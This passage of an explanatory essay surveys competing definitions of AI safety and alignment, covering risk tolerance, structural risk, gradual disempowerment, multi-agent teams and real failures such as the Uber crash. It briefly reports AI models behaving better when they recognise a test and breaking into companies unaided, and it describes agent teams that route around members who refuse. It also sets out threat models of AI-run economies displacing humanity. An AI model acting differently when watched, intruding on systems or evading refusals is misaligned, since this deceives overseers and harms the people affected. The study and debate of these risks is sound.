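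HSE has some protection against this. It doesn't treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, but it accepts that finding nothing after a long and thorough search may be some evidence of that. It also compares new hazards with similar old ones. Both are harder with AI, because a long search is less reassuring if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and it isn't clear which old hazard is similar to a model that breaks into companies by itself.

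When the probability of harm can't be known, the result depends on who has the burden of proof, even if the law tolerates some risk, as both of these laws did. In the Benzene case, the burden was on the regulator. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that this made workers bear the consequences of medical uncertainty. Stevens replied that OSHA did not need near scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions. Even so, the old limit of ten parts per million stayed in place for another seven years, so workers were protected too late. Proposition 65 put the burden on business, and Californians were warned about almost everything, including cancer risks in coffee shops.

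Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observe that governments have not agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI, and argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead. They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of risk, proposed that a nuclear plant should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk people accept in routine life. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risks and let society decide.

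Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for critical systems, because AI fails in ways that people don't. The rules for automated cars use a version of that standard, a careful human driver. The standard is easier to defend for cars, because people already drive on the same roads and there are long records of their accidents. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon has no human counterpart whose record could be used to set an acceptable level of risk.

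A narrower question may have an answer even when the general one doesn't. Khlaaf recommends assessing an AI system only for a stated operational domain, meaning the particular uses, users and conditions it is built for. Aviation regulators work this way, approving particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise letters, assessors can compare the summaries with the originals. If they check 3,000 randomly chosen letters and find that the model left out no allergies, they can be 95% confident that it omits an allergy in fewer than one in 1,000 letters. The hospital can then decide whether that is good enough. But the company that built the model also sells it for thousands of other uses, and these checks don't show how likely the model is to break into another company's computers.

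## Checking what a narrower definition leaves out

A hospital can check whether a language model leaves allergies out of its summaries. It can't see how thousands of other organisations using the same model react to each other, and these interactions can cause harm even if every system passes its own tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues meant their narrower definition to exclude such harm. They accept that agnostic learners, whose training does not change the world, could still cause catastrophes, but consider these "not of interest" because they are not specific to AI.

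They presumably mean that agnostic catastrophes are not of interest to a theory of alignment, since their introduction says the effects of automation and the abuse of personal data need "immediate and focused attention". But it also labels them "safe", which is a much stronger claim. A regulator who took that label literally would ignore some of the largest harms that researchers expect from AI.

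### Neither accident nor misuse

People often divide AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this leaves out structural risk, where a technology changes people's situation so that bad outcomes become more likely, even if it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a world war, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

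AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons:

1. Nuclear deterrence works only if each state could still retaliate after being attacked.
2. AI helps one state to process sensor data and track its rival's submarines and missiles.
3. The rival fears that it could lose its weapons in a first strike.
4. In a crisis, the rival is under pressure to escalate early, even if it only wants to defend itself.
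5. War breaks out, possibly without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. If it happened, most of the narrower definitions would leave it out. Suppose the software in step 2 learned to recognise submarines from a fixed set of recordings. It would then count as safe under Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper. It would also pass the causal tests of incentives, because a war would not raise its score. It does what the navy wanted and breaks no rule of the kind that governs self-driving cars. A limit on tolerable risk could cover it, since wars kill people, but an assessor would have to estimate how much one piece of software raises the chance of war between two particular states.

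Changing one person's or one system's behaviour often does little to reduce structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

### Many systems and no single culprit

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider how AI could lead to human extinction. They call an AI technology prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and nobody could stop it. They call a prepotent technology misaligned if humanity could not survive the changes. They use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-makers, whether these cooperate or compete and whoever built them.

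Critch and Krueger expect that any powerful AI system will soon be one of several. Once one person can delegate work to it, its makers have a reason to sell copies and other groups have a reason to build their own. The systems then affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. Critch and Krueger give the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a dramatic stock market fall that they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms.

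One of their routes to extinction runs through ordinary business:

1. People set up companies run entirely by software, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more efficient.
2. Similar companies take over mining, drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials.
3. Together, the companies can sustain and expand an economy without people, who then have nothing to trade for influence over it.
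4. The companies use up resources or produce waste until people can no longer live on the Earth. People need breathable air, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars.

No single developer built this economy, and each company may have done exactly what its founders asked. A causal diagram for one mining company would show a path from digging to profit, but pollution would probably be a side branch. Applying a risk tolerance to each company separately also fails. If 1,000 companies each add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, each is far below a tolerance of 1%, but together they add about ten points.

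Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoids this problem for self-driving cars because its rules were designed with all the cars in mind. Nobody has written equivalent rules for an economy, and a company's "proper response" to its competitors' pollution is not obvious.

Assigning responsibility afterwards would also be difficult. Critch and Krueger ask, without answering, whether system A "brought about" a disaster if A built system B and B caused it. They don't predict that any of this will happen, and they thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's survival.

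### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no sudden advance in AI and no plot by the machines. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. In the United States, pay for work amounts to about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending to about 70%. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could weaken this dependence as follows:

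1. Companies and governments that replace people with AI gain an advantage over those that don't, so the others follow or lose out.
2. People earn less, which means they also spend less and pay less tax. Strikes and boycotts lose their force, and a government with automated police has less to fear from protests.
3. Institutions have less reason to provide what people want. Where they already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
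4. The damage spreads. For example, companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more profit.
5. People lose the ability to command resources or influence decisions, and eventually perhaps to feed themselves.

Attempts to fix one part can weaken another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could buy food again, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

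They stress that all this could happen while each AI system successfully follows its own local goal, so checking for intent alignment would not detect it. The incentive tests would detect part of it. If a company rewards software for cutting its wage bill, replacing workers raises the score, so the lost jobs count as incentivised harm. The loss of political influence that follows doesn't raise the score, so it doesn't count. The engineering definition of harm leaves out both, since neither is an injury or damage to property. It would apply only at the last step, when people began to go hungry.

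The evidence for this scenario comes from incentives and historical comparisons. Earlier technologies also replaced workers, and people generally ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work, which AI may also be able to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A serious economic or political crisis along the way could slow AI development. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the process, for instance by tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

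### Teams of well-behaved agents

The same problem can appear in a group small enough for an experiment. Großmann argues that alignment does not generally "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned. Großmann describes a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which an agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default opinion. When the agents also tend to conform, the whole population can end up holding the opposite opinion. In another study Großmann describes, by Bajaj and colleagues, changing only the order in which agents interact substantially altered the group's decision.

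*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal. The researchers based each of these tasks on a case in which a US agency had penalised a company, such as a lender that raised its profits through discrimination. Another AI model graded the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

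The teams did better than single agents on business value but worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals got a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who graded 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also found a gap.

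Shen and colleagues trace the difference to how the teams worked:

1. The team divides the job, so each agent thinks about a narrow part of it and loses sight of the ethical limits on the whole.
2. If an agent refuses to take part, the others stop emailing it and carry on.
3. The agent that writes the final proposal hears only from those still taking part.

The second step could make a large difference. Suppose an agent working alone refuses half the time. If ten such agents decide independently and the others work around any that refuse, the team abandons the job only when all ten refuse, which happens about once in 1,000 attempts. Copies of one model would not decide independently, so the real effect is probably smaller.

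This experiment supports Großmann's claim only in part. The tasks deliberately set profit against ethics, so an inspector could have found an incentive to do harm by examining the team's overall goal, though perhaps not by examining each agent's smaller job. Großmann also acknowledges that none of these studies shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

### Feedback that nobody aimed for

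Predictive policing is a clearer example, because the harm can occur without anything in the system rewarding it. The software sends patrols where the police have recorded the most crime. Patrols record crime where they go, and the software uses those records to plan the next patrols. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues showing that this can produce a runaway feedback loop, even if patrols accurately record the crime wherever they are.

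Suppose a town has two districts with the same crime rate and one recorded crime each. Every day the software sends the town's only patrol to one of them, with a probability proportional to the crimes recorded there. The patrol has a 10% chance of recording a crime in either district. The first few records depend on luck, but they strongly influence where later patrols go. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one district will get more than three quarters of the patrols. If the chance of recording a crime is 11% in one district and 10% in the other, the first district's share of the patrols approaches 100% over time.

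Nobody in this example wants to police one district more heavily than its crime rate justifies, and doing so does not benefit the software. A single update looks like ordinary learning from data, as one night of Netflix's training does. Only someone who followed many updates and knew the real crime rates would see the harm.

Recommendation systems provide mixed evidence from real users. In a 2023 experiment on the social network X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to see either posts chosen by X's algorithm or posts in chronological order, and compared the two groups after seven weeks.

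*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm engaged more with the platform and moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets.

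Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views, and switching it on did not change which party they said they supported. Researchers had earlier worked with Meta on a similar experiment at the time of the 2020 US election. Facebook users who stopped getting the algorithm's feed showed no measurable change in their political attitudes.

The two studies may be compatible. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. If Facebook's algorithm had already changed which accounts people followed in this way, turning it off would not have reversed the change.

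Any definition that compares a system with doing nothing has a problem, because the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. X's algorithm has almost no effect on opinion when compared with switching the feed off today, but an effect of several percentage points when compared with never switching it on. An inspector who made only the first comparison could honestly report that the feed was harmless.

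X could have tuned the feed to favour those posts, so the X experiment does not show that the shift was an accident. A move to the right is also not a harm in itself. But a feed designed only to keep people reading could have the same effect, and it would not count under the incentive tests.

### Failures outside the software

The harms described so far are mostly predictions or small effects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that attention to designers' intentions has also led researchers to misunderstand failures that have already happened.

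On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her early enough to stop, although early commentators blamed its vision system. In their account, engineers had turned off the car's emergency brake because they feared it would look bad next to its competitors if it braked too readily. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Raji and Dobbe add that managers could review drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and that US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

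A better reward function would not have fixed any of this. Raji and Dobbe find the same pattern in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. The car failed to recognise a lorry, but investigators also blamed the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and the car's poor method of checking that the driver was paying attention.

The third case is a cancer adviser that IBM built for a hospital in Houston, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the system's advice. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients. The system was a poor choice for the job, and calling it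 misaligned would not have helped anyone see that.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that a definition of safety should consider everyone a system affects, as well as whether the system departs from its designers' intent. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the simpler view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI systems. Their definition covers bias, lost privacy and economic harm as well as threats to humanity's survival.

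They compare this with two narrower conceptions of the field, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and one limited to the methods of safety engineering. They give two reasons for preferring the broad one:

- It explains what existing research has in common. Most technical work uses present systems, and large and small harms often share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both.
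- It should prevent more harm. A narrower field would set some projects aside automatically, without asking how much good they could do, and companies could use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting regulation.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a broad field that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. If its rankings were always correct, this field would do better than one that excluded some projects in advance, but a real field might neglect rare catastrophes because everyday harms are easier to study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it won't turn out to deserve more priority than other work.

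Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider the objection that their conception is so broad as to be trivial, which resembles the complaint in the 2020 paper. They answer that it leaves out work with other aims, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power or using AI to improve political representation. It also leaves out combustion engines, because it covers only harm from AI. But they are defining a research field, which can reasonably be much broader than a verdict on a product, just as medicine covers every disease while doctors still need a different name for each. Someone could accept everything they say and still deny that drivers losing their jobs makes a taxi fleet misaligned.

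### A different name and a different remedy

The best defence of a narrow definition is that these harms are serious but are not alignment failures. Großmann thinks they may become a major source of harm from AI, but wants to keep them separate from misalignment so that the term does not become a catch-all.

The harms also call for different remedies from different people, as the table shows.

| Harm | What could reduce it | Who could do it |
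|---|---|---|
| The Uber crash | Keeping the emergency brake on and supervising test drivers | The company and its regulator |
| Runaway policing of one district | Correcting crime records for where patrols went | The police and their software supplier |
| Unethical proposals from a team of agents | Testing the whole team as well as each agent | The business that runs the team |
| Pressure to strike first in a nuclear crisis | Arms-control agreements | Governments acting together |
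| Gradual disempowerment | Taxing AI revenue and limiting what AI systems may own | Legislatures in many countries |

Retraining a model would do little for most of these cases. If an incident report called the Uber crash an alignment failure, readers might look for a fault in the software and overlook the managers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise want historians and social scientists to work on structural risk, because scholars in those fields study how wars and climate change can happen without anyone wanting them. The two cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as an example of countries managing such a risk together.

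This defence supports the 2020 paper's decision not to call agnostic harm misalignment, but not its decision to call such harm safe. Shalev-Shwartz has not treated AI risk as settled. In 2023 he co-authored *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, though that does not show whether he had changed his mind about the definition.

The defence also depends on someone being responsible for the harms that the definition leaves out. Accident investigators could examine Uber's managers because investigating crashes was already their job, however the failure was classified. It is hard to name a body with a similar job for gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.
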